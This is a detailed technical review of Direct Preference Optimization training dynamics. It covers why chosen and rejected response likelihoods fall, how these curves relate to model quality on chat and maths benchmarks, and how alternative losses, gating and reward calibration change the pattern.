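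For whole responses, the factor is also hard to interpret because it depends so much on length. If the chosen and rejected responses have log-likelihoods of −120 and −180, the factor is e⁶⁰, even if the only reason for the difference is that the rejected response is 50% longer.

Yan and colleagues first illustrated their account with a toy model, a small network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the chosen responses at first became more likely, but later declined as the rejected ones approached zero and the two unseen responses gained. This order fits the explanation. But Yan and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 passes over the same few examples, and they say that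 it exaggerates the effect.

They then trained two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on maths problems. For the on-policy data, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst, which gave 5,826 pairs after filtering. For the off-policy data, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from a 7B Qwen model. The table gives the change in average log-likelihood per token over one pass, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two maths tests. Before DPO, that share was 32.2% for the 13B model and 44.5% for the 33B model.

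| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B: chosen, rejected | 33B: chosen, rejected | Full marks: 13B, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050, −0.059 | −0.003, −0.004 | 37.1%, 47.5% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051, −0.306 | +0.158, −0.073 | 32.9%, 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068, −0.174 | +0.002, −0.313 | 28.3%, 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085, −0.116 | +0.057, −0.078 | 26.8%, 46.6% |

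In Yan and colleagues' table, the chosen responses became less likely only in the row for fully on-policy data, where the rejected responses fell most slowly. This was true for both models. In the other three rows, the rejected responses fell much faster and the chosen ones became more likely. This pattern counts against the idea that a rapid drop in the rejected response drags the chosen one down, which would make the chosen response safest with fully on-policy data. Yan and colleagues take the slow fall of the rejected responses as support for their account, and emphasise that fully on-policy data also gave the best scores.

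The KL argument fits this result better. When both responses come from the reference model itself, the average of their two log-ratios should be slightly negative, and for the 33B model it was. The fit is only approximate because the best and worst of eight answers aren't random samples. The 13B model also trained on the 33B model's answers, but assigned them a much lower likelihood than the 33B model did, so its data was only loosely on-policy. Shared tokens may have contributed too, since two answers by the same model tend to resemble each other.

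The paper also plots the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability during the on-policy run, and the slope for the rejected response grows. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that slope contains a factor of 1/p, which grows whenever the rejected response's probability p falls, whatever happens to the chosen response.

A developer can check this explanation in a real run by looking at how low the rejected curve is, per token, when the chosen curve turns down. If the chosen curve turns down while the two groups are still about equally likely, the unequal pull can't be the main reason. If it turns down only after the rejected curve has collapsed, the explanation remains possible. Measuring the gradient norms for a few pairs at that point would show whether the rejected gradients have become larger.

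The pair's weight in the loss can also help identify the cause. If it has shrunk almost to zero and the chosen response's log-likelihood keeps falling, the cause is most likely the updates from other pairs.

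## How well the curves predict the quality of the trained model

Several studies have compared the curves with the quality of the text the models write, and the two are only loosely related. Past a certain point, a higher chosen curve or a wider margin between the chosen and rejected curves often goes with worse answers. That point varies with the task, the data and the model.

### Chat models did best in the middle range

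Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the assumption on two instruction-tuned models from Cohere, Command R 7B and Command R 35B. They trained on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1 and has an extra term to keep the chosen response likely. They tried six values of each loss's main setting, and each run made one pass over the data.

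They measured the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs, per token and without subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods. To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to score its answers and a competitor's. The win probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so a lead of 1 point gives 0.73.

Win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo rose and then fell as the chosen log-likelihood increased. A quadratic curve fitted the points with about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but the improvement is sizeable for one extra parameter. The best checkpoints did not have the highest chosen log-likelihood for a given rejected log-likelihood. Win probability often fell when the margin between the two was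 very wide, especially under DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps.

Answer length is one possible explanation, since automatic judges often prefer longer answers. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the chosen log-likelihood and the length of the model's answers (−0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B). But a correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, and the relationship to be explained is hump-shaped, so this result doesn't rule out length.

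They attribute this to the diversity of the outputs. Within each loss, runs with a lower chosen log-likelihood tended to produce more diverse text across prompts, measured by the number of distinct word sequences. They argue that some extra diversity helps a model handle unfamiliar prompts, but too much introduces irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. This is plausible, but the runs also differed in how strongly the loss constrained the policy, which affects much more than diversity.

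On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of short-answer factual questions, models with a higher chosen log-likelihood scored higher, by contrast. This is partly an artefact of the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. Asked where Dakar is on the world map, a high-likelihood model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. Another model wrote two correct sentences that included the word and scored 8.7%. When GPT-4o judged correctness on Natural Questions instead, all the scores rose but the trend remained.

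### Two warning signs

If a moderate fall in the chosen curve can help, a developer needs to know when the fall has gone too far. Shi and colleagues propose tracking the total probability of the model's ten most likely next tokens and the entropy across those ten, which shows how evenly the model spreads probability among them.

The hypothetical example below uses three tokens instead of ten. The entropy is in bits, after rescaling the three probabilities to sum to one.

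| Stage | Token from the chosen response | Second token | Third token | Total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Moderate fall | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| Entropy turns down | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Total falls | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

At first, the chosen token loses probability to close alternatives, so the entropy rises. If the chosen token keeps falling and the entropy starts to fall too, the model is concentrating probability on other tokens. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often turned down at about the time win probability peaked. In the hinge runs, the entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, which makes unlikely tokens more common in sampled text. The researchers warn that this can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

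Falling entropy is a warning only when the chosen log-likelihood is falling too, because entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in good answers. In that case, the chosen log-likelihood usually rises. Rescaling the probabilities also matters, because otherwise a drop in their total changes the entropy even if the relative probabilities stay the same.

The evidence for both signs comes from comparing plots, which doesn't establish how often the signs would give a false alarm. In the 7B runs on the private dataset, win probability improved when the entropy began to rise again, so a rule that ended training at the first downturn could have stopped it too early.

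Whether rising entropy is a good or bad sign also depends on the training method. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained small Pythia models by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The entropy term was stable or declining in their good runs and rising in the runs that had deteriorated. An entropy threshold tuned for DPO could therefore be badly wrong for a different kind of training.

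### Quality can peak early in training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied when quality peaks. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (another hinge loss). For each loss and size, they tried seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones at four checkpoints during the single training pass and again at its end.

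The runs with a small β typically reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference model. The checkpoints were too far apart to locate the peak precisely. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses. The 6.9B model was also less prone to it than the 1B model, which began to deteriorate almost immediately.

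The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

R(d) = d × ( a − b × log d )

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. For positive b, the curve rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had studied the same kind of decline in models trained to earn high scores from an imperfect reward model. They measured changes in real quality with a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

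The formula fits the win rates well, although a quadratic in d does about equally well. A developer can't use it to decide in advance when to stop, because estimating a and b requires win rates from models that have already passed the peak, or at least come close to it. Distance alone is also not enough to predict whether a model will collapse. Two of Çağatan and Akgün's models, a 1B and a 2.8B, ended at almost the same KL divergence, but only the 2.8B model had collapsed.

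Rafailov's group also plotted win rate against the average log-ratio of held-out chosen responses. As the chosen responses became less likely, the win rate rose and then fell. The group concludes that in the standard pipeline, falling likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement". But that pipeline starts with SFT on the chosen responses, so by the KL argument the fall mostly measures how far the policy has moved. The policy has to move to improve, but that doesn't mean the fall causes the improvement.

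The usual training metrics were even less informative. Reward accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Angelica Chen and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy and win rate diverge late in training is consistent with these results. The training loss predicted win rate no better. Some of the scatter in the loss is expected, because the same margin gives different losses in runs with different β. Reward accuracy avoids this problem because multiplying a margin by β never changes its sign.

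A small example in the paper shows that even the lowest possible loss may not indicate a model's quality. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two contradictory votes, one for the first response over the second and one for the second over the first. A model can minimise the DPO loss by splitting its probability equally between those two responses, but also by putting all its probability on the third, which nobody has compared with anything.

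### In maths, keeping the chosen response likely can help or hurt

The strongest case for a high chosen curve comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and built about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained on these pairs with DPO, either alone or with an added SFT term averaged per token. They used a similar procedure for ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

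| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the SFT term. On the other two tests, they became barely more likely under plain DPO and clearly more likely with the SFT term. In all three cases, the chosen curve rose for the model with the highest accuracy.

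The curves don't predict whether accuracy will improve, or by how much. Under plain DPO, the chosen curve fell on GSM8K, yet accuracy rose by 6.2 points. The chosen curves on ARC-Challenge and MATH were both nearly flat, but accuracy rose by 5 points on one and didn't improve on the other. SFT raised both curves on GSM8K, but its accuracy ended 7.9 points below that of DPO with the SFT term.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the same kind of term had the opposite effect. The models were trained to solve maths problems over several turns, using repeated rounds of a multi-turn version of DPO. At step 200 of the third round, the smoothed log-likelihoods were −126 for chosen responses and −222 for rejected ones with the SFT term, compared with −166 and −350 without it. The run without the term had a wider margin and produced the more accurate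 model, even though its chosen responses were much less likely.

The paper's explanation is that the term helps when the model is substantially underfitted after SFT, meaning that it hasn't learned to reproduce good solutions. Llama-2-70B-chat had been trained as a general chatbot, so it may well have had more to gain from imitation. However, the term still helped when the GSM8K researchers started from a model that had already been through SFT on the chosen solutions. From there, plain DPO reached 60.3% and DPO with the term reached 73.1%.

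In Yan and colleagues' maths experiment, too, the chosen curve fell only in the setting that gave the highest scores. So a rising chosen curve isn't necessarily a better sign than a falling one, even when every chosen response has a correct final answer.

### How many good answers there are, and how good the chosen ones are

The curves predict quality better for some tasks than others, partly because tasks differ in how many acceptable answers they have. If a short factual question has only one correct reply and the model's probability of giving it drops from 0.7 to 0.5, accuracy on that question drops by 20 percentage points. But a request for a description of a house has a huge number of good answers. Any one description can become a million times less likely without any loss of quality, provided the probability goes to other good descriptions.

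Maths solutions are somewhere in between. There are many ways to write a correct solution, but a single wrong number can ruin it. The effect of a fall in log-likelihood therefore depends on which tokens lose probability. A fall spread over connecting phrases may be harmless, but the same total fall concentrated on the numbers in a calculation is probably harmful.

The quality of the trained model also depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. A rising chosen curve means the model is becoming more likely to write those responses. If they come from a weaker model, or are just the less bad of two poor answers, the model may be learning to write worse.

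Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, provide the best evidence here on the quality of the chosen responses. They trained the 8B SFT version of Tulu 3 on datasets whose quality they controlled with a reward model's scores. The table gives six versions of UltraFeedback, sorted by the average score of the chosen responses. The gap is that average minus the average score of the rejected responses. Win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. The model scored 12.7% before DPO.

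| Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The datasets in the table rank in the same order by win rate as by chosen score. The dataset with the widest gap between chosen and rejected scores ranks only third by win rate. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

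In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best available chosen responses and changed only the rejected ones. They report no consistent trend across benchmarks, but on AlpacaEval the win rate with UltraFeedback rose steadily from 33.6% to 36.5% as the rejected responses got worse. Improving the chosen responses from low quality to the best available, while keeping the worst rejected responses, raised the win rate much more, from 25.8% to 36.5%.

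The gap in these experiments is a property of the data, fixed before training, and not the log-likelihood margin that DPO produces. The study relates the data to benchmark scores without using likelihood curves, but its results suggest that two runs with similar-looking curves can produce very different models if one run's chosen responses are of higher quality.

Poor chosen responses can also harm a model in ways that a single benchmark doesn't measure. With low-quality chosen responses from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 12.7% to 15.2%, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 74.3% to 66.5%.

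A developer can check the data before training by having the reference model answer a few hundred of the prompts. The same reward model then scores these answers and the chosen responses. If the chosen responses score clearly higher, the developer has a good reason to want their curve to rise. If they score lower, a fall is less worrying, and adding an SFT term would probably be a mistake. The scores are only estimates of quality, so it helps to read some of the pairs with large score differences.

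The evidence in the GSM8K paper comes almost entirely from solutions the model wrote itself. Its researchers say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary when the responses come from other models, or how well their method would work on general instructions without a clear best answer. Another limit is that the DPO experiments described here, apart from Pan's, date from 2024, and none used a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Larger and better-trained models might peak later, as the 6.9B Pythia model did compared with the 1B one, but this extrapolates from small models.

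### Choosing checkpoints and reading their answers

Generating and judging answers takes far more computation than scoring fixed pairs, so the curves are most useful for deciding where to spend that effort. Since quality can peak after a quarter of the data, a developer should save several checkpoints before that point and not only at the end. The following changes are good reasons to pause a run and sample from it:

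- The entropy of the top ten tokens turns down while the chosen log-likelihood is still falling.
- The total probability of the top ten tokens starts to shrink.
- Held-out chosen responses lose much more log-likelihood per token than the reference model's own samples do.

It makes sense to sample from the checkpoints just before and just after the change, and from the reference model. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping automatically when entropy drops below a threshold. But there is no general value for that threshold, and their own 7B runs recovered, which is a reason to read the sampled answers before stopping.

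The sample has to be large enough to show which checkpoint is better. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 2-point difference between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better. As with the fixed pairs, the prompts should be the same for every checkpoint. The highest score among ten checkpoints is partly luck, so the top checkpoint needs a second test on new prompts.

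For tasks with checkable answers, accuracy is a better measure than a judge's preference. The GSM8K researchers picked their checkpoint by testing on 1,000 held-out problems, then retrained for the same number of steps with those problems added to the training data.

Some failures show up only in generated text. The curves can't show whether an answer is true, whether it changes language halfway through, or whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, for example, training a model to prefer refusals made it refuse less often. A win rate can also hide such failures because it averages over prompts, so someone should read a few dozen answers from each candidate checkpoint, starting with the prompts on which the newer checkpoint lost to the older one.

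## Comparing alignment methods by their curves, and changing the pattern

A developer can change the pattern by changing the loss, without collecting new data. In the one-step calculation, the model and the pair determine the two gradients, so the loss affects the direction of the curves only through d_w / d_l, the ratio of the weights it puts on the chosen and rejected gradients. When both curves fall, most remedies raise this ratio, and they differ mainly in when they do so and for which pairs.

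### Eight losses side by side

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR with nine losses, each at a single setting. The table below includes six of those losses, along with results from Chen and colleagues, who trained mainly on UltraFeedback. It also covers KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) and DIL-BCE (derived from imitation learning), two losses that score each response separately.

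Δ_w and Δ_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, m is the raw margin, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and λ is the weight of an extra term. KTO has one weight for each response.

| Method | What the loss rewards | d_w / d_l | Pattern on TL;DR | Pattern in Chen's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A larger relative margin | 1 | Both fall, but both rise in one Mistral plot | Both fall on Pythia; chosen drifts down on Qwen2.5-7B |
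| IPO | A relative margin close to a target | 1, or the length ratio if the code averages over tokens | Both fall, per token | Both fall on Pythia |
| SimPO | A per-token margin above a target | Length of rejected ÷ length of chosen | Both fall, per token | Mixed on Pythia-410M; both fall on Pythia-2.8B |
| CPO | A larger raw margin and a likely chosen response | 1 + λ / (β σ(−βm)) | Chosen rises | Both rise on Pythia |
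| DPOP | A larger relative margin, with a penalty if the chosen response falls below the reference | 1 above the reference, 1 + λ/β below it | Chosen rises | No run |
| KTO | A more likely chosen response and a less likely rejected one, scored separately | λ_w σ′(Δ_w) / (λ_l σ′(Δ_l)) | No run | No run |
| SPPO | Log-likelihoods near two distant targets, 1/β and −1/β | (1/β − log π(y_w)) / (1/β + log π(y_l)) | Split | No run |
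| DIL-BCE | A chosen response above the reference and a rejected one below it, scored separately | σ(−Δ_w) / σ(Δ_l) | No run | Mostly split |

The other three losses in the TL;DR comparison produced results like those of similar losses. R-DPO, which adds a length correction to DPO but keeps the ratio at 1, lowered both curves. RRHF and SLiC-HF include a likelihood term for the chosen response, as CPO does, and the chosen curve rose under both. Yuan and colleagues also write that the two curves rose and fell together under all nine losses. This presumably refers to fluctuations from one measurement to the next, since they report that the curves diverged under SPPO.

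Most of the rows fit the idea that a higher ratio protects the chosen response, but SimPO fits less well. Longer responses usually have larger gradients. If gradient norms grew in proportion to length, SimPO's ratio would always be in the middle of the disentanglement band, the range of ratios where the chosen response's likelihood rises and the rejected one's falls. But both of its per-token curves fell on TL;DR. Either the norms don't follow length that closely or other pairs in the batch had more effect.

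SPPO's split is also hard to explain by the ratio alone. With log-likelihoods of −120 and −118, the ratio is 1.27 when 1/β is 1,000 and only 1.02 when 1/β is 10,000. It gets closer to 1 as 1/β grows, and Yuan and colleagues describe 1/β as extremely large in practice. SPPO also differs from DPO in that its pushes hardly weaken during training, because the targets are so far away.

Unlike DPO, DIL-BCE reacts to the level of the two curves. Its ratio starts at 1. If both log-likelihoods fall by 2, the ratio rises to 7.4, which favours pushing the chosen response up. If both rise by 2, it drops to 0.14, which favours pushing the rejected one down. Both pushes also fade early, and each is below 2% of its maximum once the chosen log-likelihood has risen by 4 and the rejected one has fallen by 4. KTO also scores the responses separately, but σ′ is the same for a rise of 2 as for a fall of 2, so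 in the simplified form in the table, a shared fall leaves KTO's ratio unchanged. Yuan and colleagues conclude that KTO's pattern depends on how the developer sets its two weights.

The patterns depend on the loss, its settings and the model. Losses that score the two responses separately split the curves more often in Chen and colleagues' runs, but DDRO on Pythia-2.8B was an exception. SimPO stayed fairly close to the band on Pythia-410M but often dropped below it on the larger Pythia model. The name of a loss can also be ambiguous. The TL;DR runs used TRL, whose version of IPO averages log-likelihoods over tokens, while the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper sums them.

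### A stronger push on the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term to the preference loss:

L = L_DPO − λ × log π(y_w | x)

The term adds λ to d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. DPO's own pushes shrink as the margin grows while λ stays fixed, so the ratio d_w/d_l rises during training. Suppose β is 0.1, λ is 1 and the chosen response has 100 tokens. If the code averages the extra term over tokens, it adds 0.01 to d_w. The ratio is then 1.2 at the start, 1.4 at a relative margin of 10 and 3.1 at a margin of 30. If the code sums over tokens, the ratio starts at 21, and training is close to plain SFT from the first step.

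Two developers who both report λ = 1 can therefore get very different curves. Because the ratio rises gradually, a run can also begin with a split and end with both curves rising. As described earlier, this kind of term, which ORPO also includes, improved accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it in a study of multi-turn maths.

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues designed for pairs of near-identical responses, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues use, the loss is

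L = −log σ( β × relative margin − λ × max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x)) )

Above the reference level, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. Below it, d_w / d_l jumps to 1 + λ/β. The TL;DR runs used λ = 50, so with β = 0.1 the ratio would be 501. If the code also multiplies the penalty by β, the ratio is 1 + λ, or 51, which is still far above the band for most pairs.

The penalty also increases the weight on well-separated pairs when the chosen log-likelihood is below its reference level. At a relative margin of 10, DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.27. If the chosen log-likelihood is just 0.1 below its reference level, DPOP's penalty is 5 and the weight rises to 0.98. Such a strong correction probably also raises the log-likelihood of similar responses, which may be why the average chosen curve rose in the TL;DR runs instead of staying at the reference level.

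### A weaker push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( β × [ Δ_w − f × Δ_l ] )

The ratio of the pushes becomes 1/f, so it is about 1.05 when f is 0.95 and 2 when f is 0.5. The loss now also depends on the level of the curves. If both log-likelihoods rise by 20 and f is 0.95, the bracket grows by 20 − 19 = 1, so the loss falls even though the margin hasn't changed.

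When f is greater than 1, the effect reverses, and the loss can keep falling towards zero as both responses become less likely. In a test with f set to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

After one training step with f below 1, the paper's loss leaves the chosen log-likelihood higher than DPO does by (1 − f) times a quantity with the same sign as the inner product of the two gradients. On the UltraFeedback test set, this quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs. But a second quantity, which governs the margin, was negative for 81.7%, so for most pairs, pushing the rejected response down less also reduces the gain in margin. In full training runs on UltraFeedback, reward accuracy rose as f approached 1, while the chosen responses became less likely.

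The effect on answers is less clear. The researchers tested ten fixed values of f and six schedules that changed f during training. Here are some of the MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
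| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the sixteen variants beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen. With that many attempts on a test of 80 questions, the best variant's lead could easily be luck. The scores for small f are more informative, because every fixed value from 0.5 to 0.75 did worse than DPO on both models despite a high chosen curve.

Mouiche and Bahi argue that a loss shouldn't weaken every rejected response equally, because many of them still teach the model something. Their Gate-DPO replaces the fixed f with a gate g, which they calculate separately for each pair:

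g = σ( α × (s − τ) )

In the sequence-level version, s is the rejected response's typical token probability (the geometric mean), the threshold τ is 0.10, and α is 50. When s is 0.20, the gate is 0.99, so the loss is almost the same as DPO's. The gate falls to 0.5 when s is 0.10 and to 0.08 when s is 0.05. The token-level version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and a much lower threshold. It is a milder correction because its gate never drops below about 0.44.

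The push on the chosen response is 1/g times the push on the rejected one, because training treats the gate as a constant when it computes gradients. However, the gate doesn't always make the push on the rejected response weaker than DPO's. Suppose the chosen response's log-likelihood hasn't changed, the rejected one's has fallen by 30, β is 0.1 and the gate is 0.5. DPO would push on both responses with a strength of 0.0047. The gated loss computes a smaller margin between them, so it pushes on the chosen response with a strength of 0.018 and on the rejected one with 0.009. Both pushes are stronger than DPO's, but the push on the chosen response is now twice as strong as the push on the rejected one.

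The table shows changes in log-likelihood since SFT for Pythia-410M, trained for several passes on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Cal-DPO steers the implicit reward towards a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

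The last column is the best evidence for gating, since the loss doesn't act directly on unrelated responses. But Cal-DPO came close without a gate, so limiting how far the rewards can move may account for much of the benefit. DPO-Shift barely differed from DPO here, and its margin was slightly larger, contrary to the trade-off described in its paper. This suggests that f was near 1 for all or most of the run.

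Gating can fail if its threshold, τ, is poorly chosen. In one variant, Mouiche and Bahi started from a different SFT model and lowered τ to 0.03. The gate hardly activated on Pythia-410M, and the chosen log-likelihood fell by 5.42. Before a full run, a developer should therefore calculate s for a sample of rejected responses and check that the threshold falls within the range of those values.

*ACPO* applies the same principle to vision-language models. It constrains the rejected side of the loss but not the chosen side. This suits the DPO run described earlier, in which the rejected reward fell steeply.

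### Changing the penalty, the tokens or the pairs

Other remedies don't set the ratio directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual KL penalty is the average of t log t over the reference model's responses, where t is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset is smallest when the policy lowers the probability of each one to 1/e of its reference value. This is the source of the 1/e in the proof described earlier.

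Replacing t log t with another function f gives the loss

L = −log σ( β × [ f′(t_w) − f′(t_l) ] )

where f′ is the slope of f. For t log t the slope is log t + 1, the ones cancel, and the result is DPO. A function whose lowest point is at t = 1 removes the incentive to make dataset responses less likely. One example is ½(log t)², which is nonconvex because it bends the other way once t exceeds e. Its slope becomes extremely steep as t approaches zero. With β at 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, a fall of 4 in the rejected log-likelihood makes the bracket times β about 22, so the pushes almost vanish. DPO would need a relative margin of about 218 to get that far. With this function, training stops pushing before the rejected response has fallen very far, which leaves less opportunity for the chosen one to follow. The proof still doesn't cover the path of training, so a developer has to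 plot the curves.

To address the shared tokens directly, Yuan and colleagues propose a loss that counts only the tokens that distinguish the two responses, using masks that the model learns during training. They give no experimental results for it. Razin and colleagues instead change the data, removing pairs with a high CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are.

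### Reward calibration

Reward calibration, the rescaling method from Chen and colleagues, works with any loss whose two pushes have a known formula. At each step, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the two log-likelihoods, and calculate d_w and d_l from the formula for the loss.
2. Estimate the gradient norms ‖g_w‖ and ‖g_l‖ from the trainable parameters nearest the output.
3. Set the target ratio to ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖, the middle of the band.
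4. Smooth the logarithms of the norms and pushes with a running average, because single batches are noisy.
5. Take the square root of the target ratio divided by the current one. Limit this factor so that the result stays inside the current band.
6. Multiply the chosen response's push by the factor and divide the rejected response's push by it.

Calibration changes only the gradients, so the reported loss stays the same. For the earlier example with norms of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the target is 1.5 and DPO's ratio is 1, so the factor is √1.5, or about 1.22. Without calibration, the chosen log-likelihood changed by −0.8 and the rejected one by −4.2. With it, they change by about +1.0 and −1.5. The chosen log-likelihood now rises while the rejected one falls, but the margin grows by about 2.4 instead of 3.4.

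Yuan and colleagues had already proposed the same target ratio, which amounts to dividing each gradient by its own norm. The later paper adds a practical way to estimate the ratio and a broad set of tests. Calibration adds little training time. On Mistral-7B, training took about 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without.

After training, Chen and colleagues averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths:

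| Loss | Mistral-7B, without → with | Qwen2.5-7B, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| DDRO | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |
| CPO | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| SimPO | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |

Calibration improved DPO by 12.18 points on Mistral-7B but by only 0.48 on Qwen2.5-7B. It hardly changed the results for losses that were already stable. Based on the standard errors of the individual tests, each Qwen average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so most changes in that column are too small to interpret.

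### A better method or a rescued run?

Nearly all of the 12-point gain comes from avoiding a drop in score that occurred in the uncalibrated run. A separate table lists an average of 36.13 for a Mistral-7B baseline, presumably the model before preference training. Calibrated DPO therefore ended 0.31 points above its starting score.

That loss is odd. The uncalibrated DPO model scored close to chance on ARC (22.70%, with mostly four-option questions) and MMLU-Pro (11.66%, with up to ten options). But it scored 37.60% on GSM8K, slightly above the baseline's 36.69%, and a model that had really collapsed would be unlikely to still solve maths problems that well. The failed DDRO run had the same scores on ARC, MMLU-Pro and BBH to two decimal places, although it scored zero on both maths tests. Both models could have always picked the same option, or something could have gone wrong in the evaluation.

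The results after two passes over the data add to the doubt. Without calibration, DPO averaged 24.26 after one pass and 36.84 after two. The learning rate was constant, so if both runs used the same data order, the longer run must have been in the supposedly collapsed state at its halfway point. With calibration, the two-pass average was 36.93, only 0.09 higher than without it.

On this evidence, the large gain seems to come from rescuing a failed run, and possibly from correcting a faulty measurement. Preventing failures would still be useful, but the experiment doesn't establish how often they happen. The learning rate on Mistral-7B was also very low, at 3 × 10⁻⁷, while Yuan and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the same kind of adapter training. The low rate may be why all the successful Mistral runs finished so close to the baseline, whichever loss they used.

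Pythia-2.8B provides better evidence of a real improvement. Calibration raised the four-benchmark average from 26.91 to 28.77 for DPO and from 26.70 to 28.98 for IPO, and no run scored near zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56% against the uncalibrated baseline. For DIL-BCE, which already split the curves, the win rate was 51.43%. This difference is consistent with calibration helping mainly when the original ratio is wrong for the model. However, these results come from one small model, and a lower learning rate might also have helped uncalibrated DPO.

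### Judging a run after the loss has changed

When a loss is designed to keep the chosen log-likelihood from falling, the chosen curve is weaker evidence of a healthy run. Under plain DPO, the chosen log-likelihood can rise or fall, so a steep fall is a useful warning. With a strong SFT term or DPOP's penalty, a fall on the training pairs is much less likely, even if the model is memorising the responses or getting worse at other tasks.

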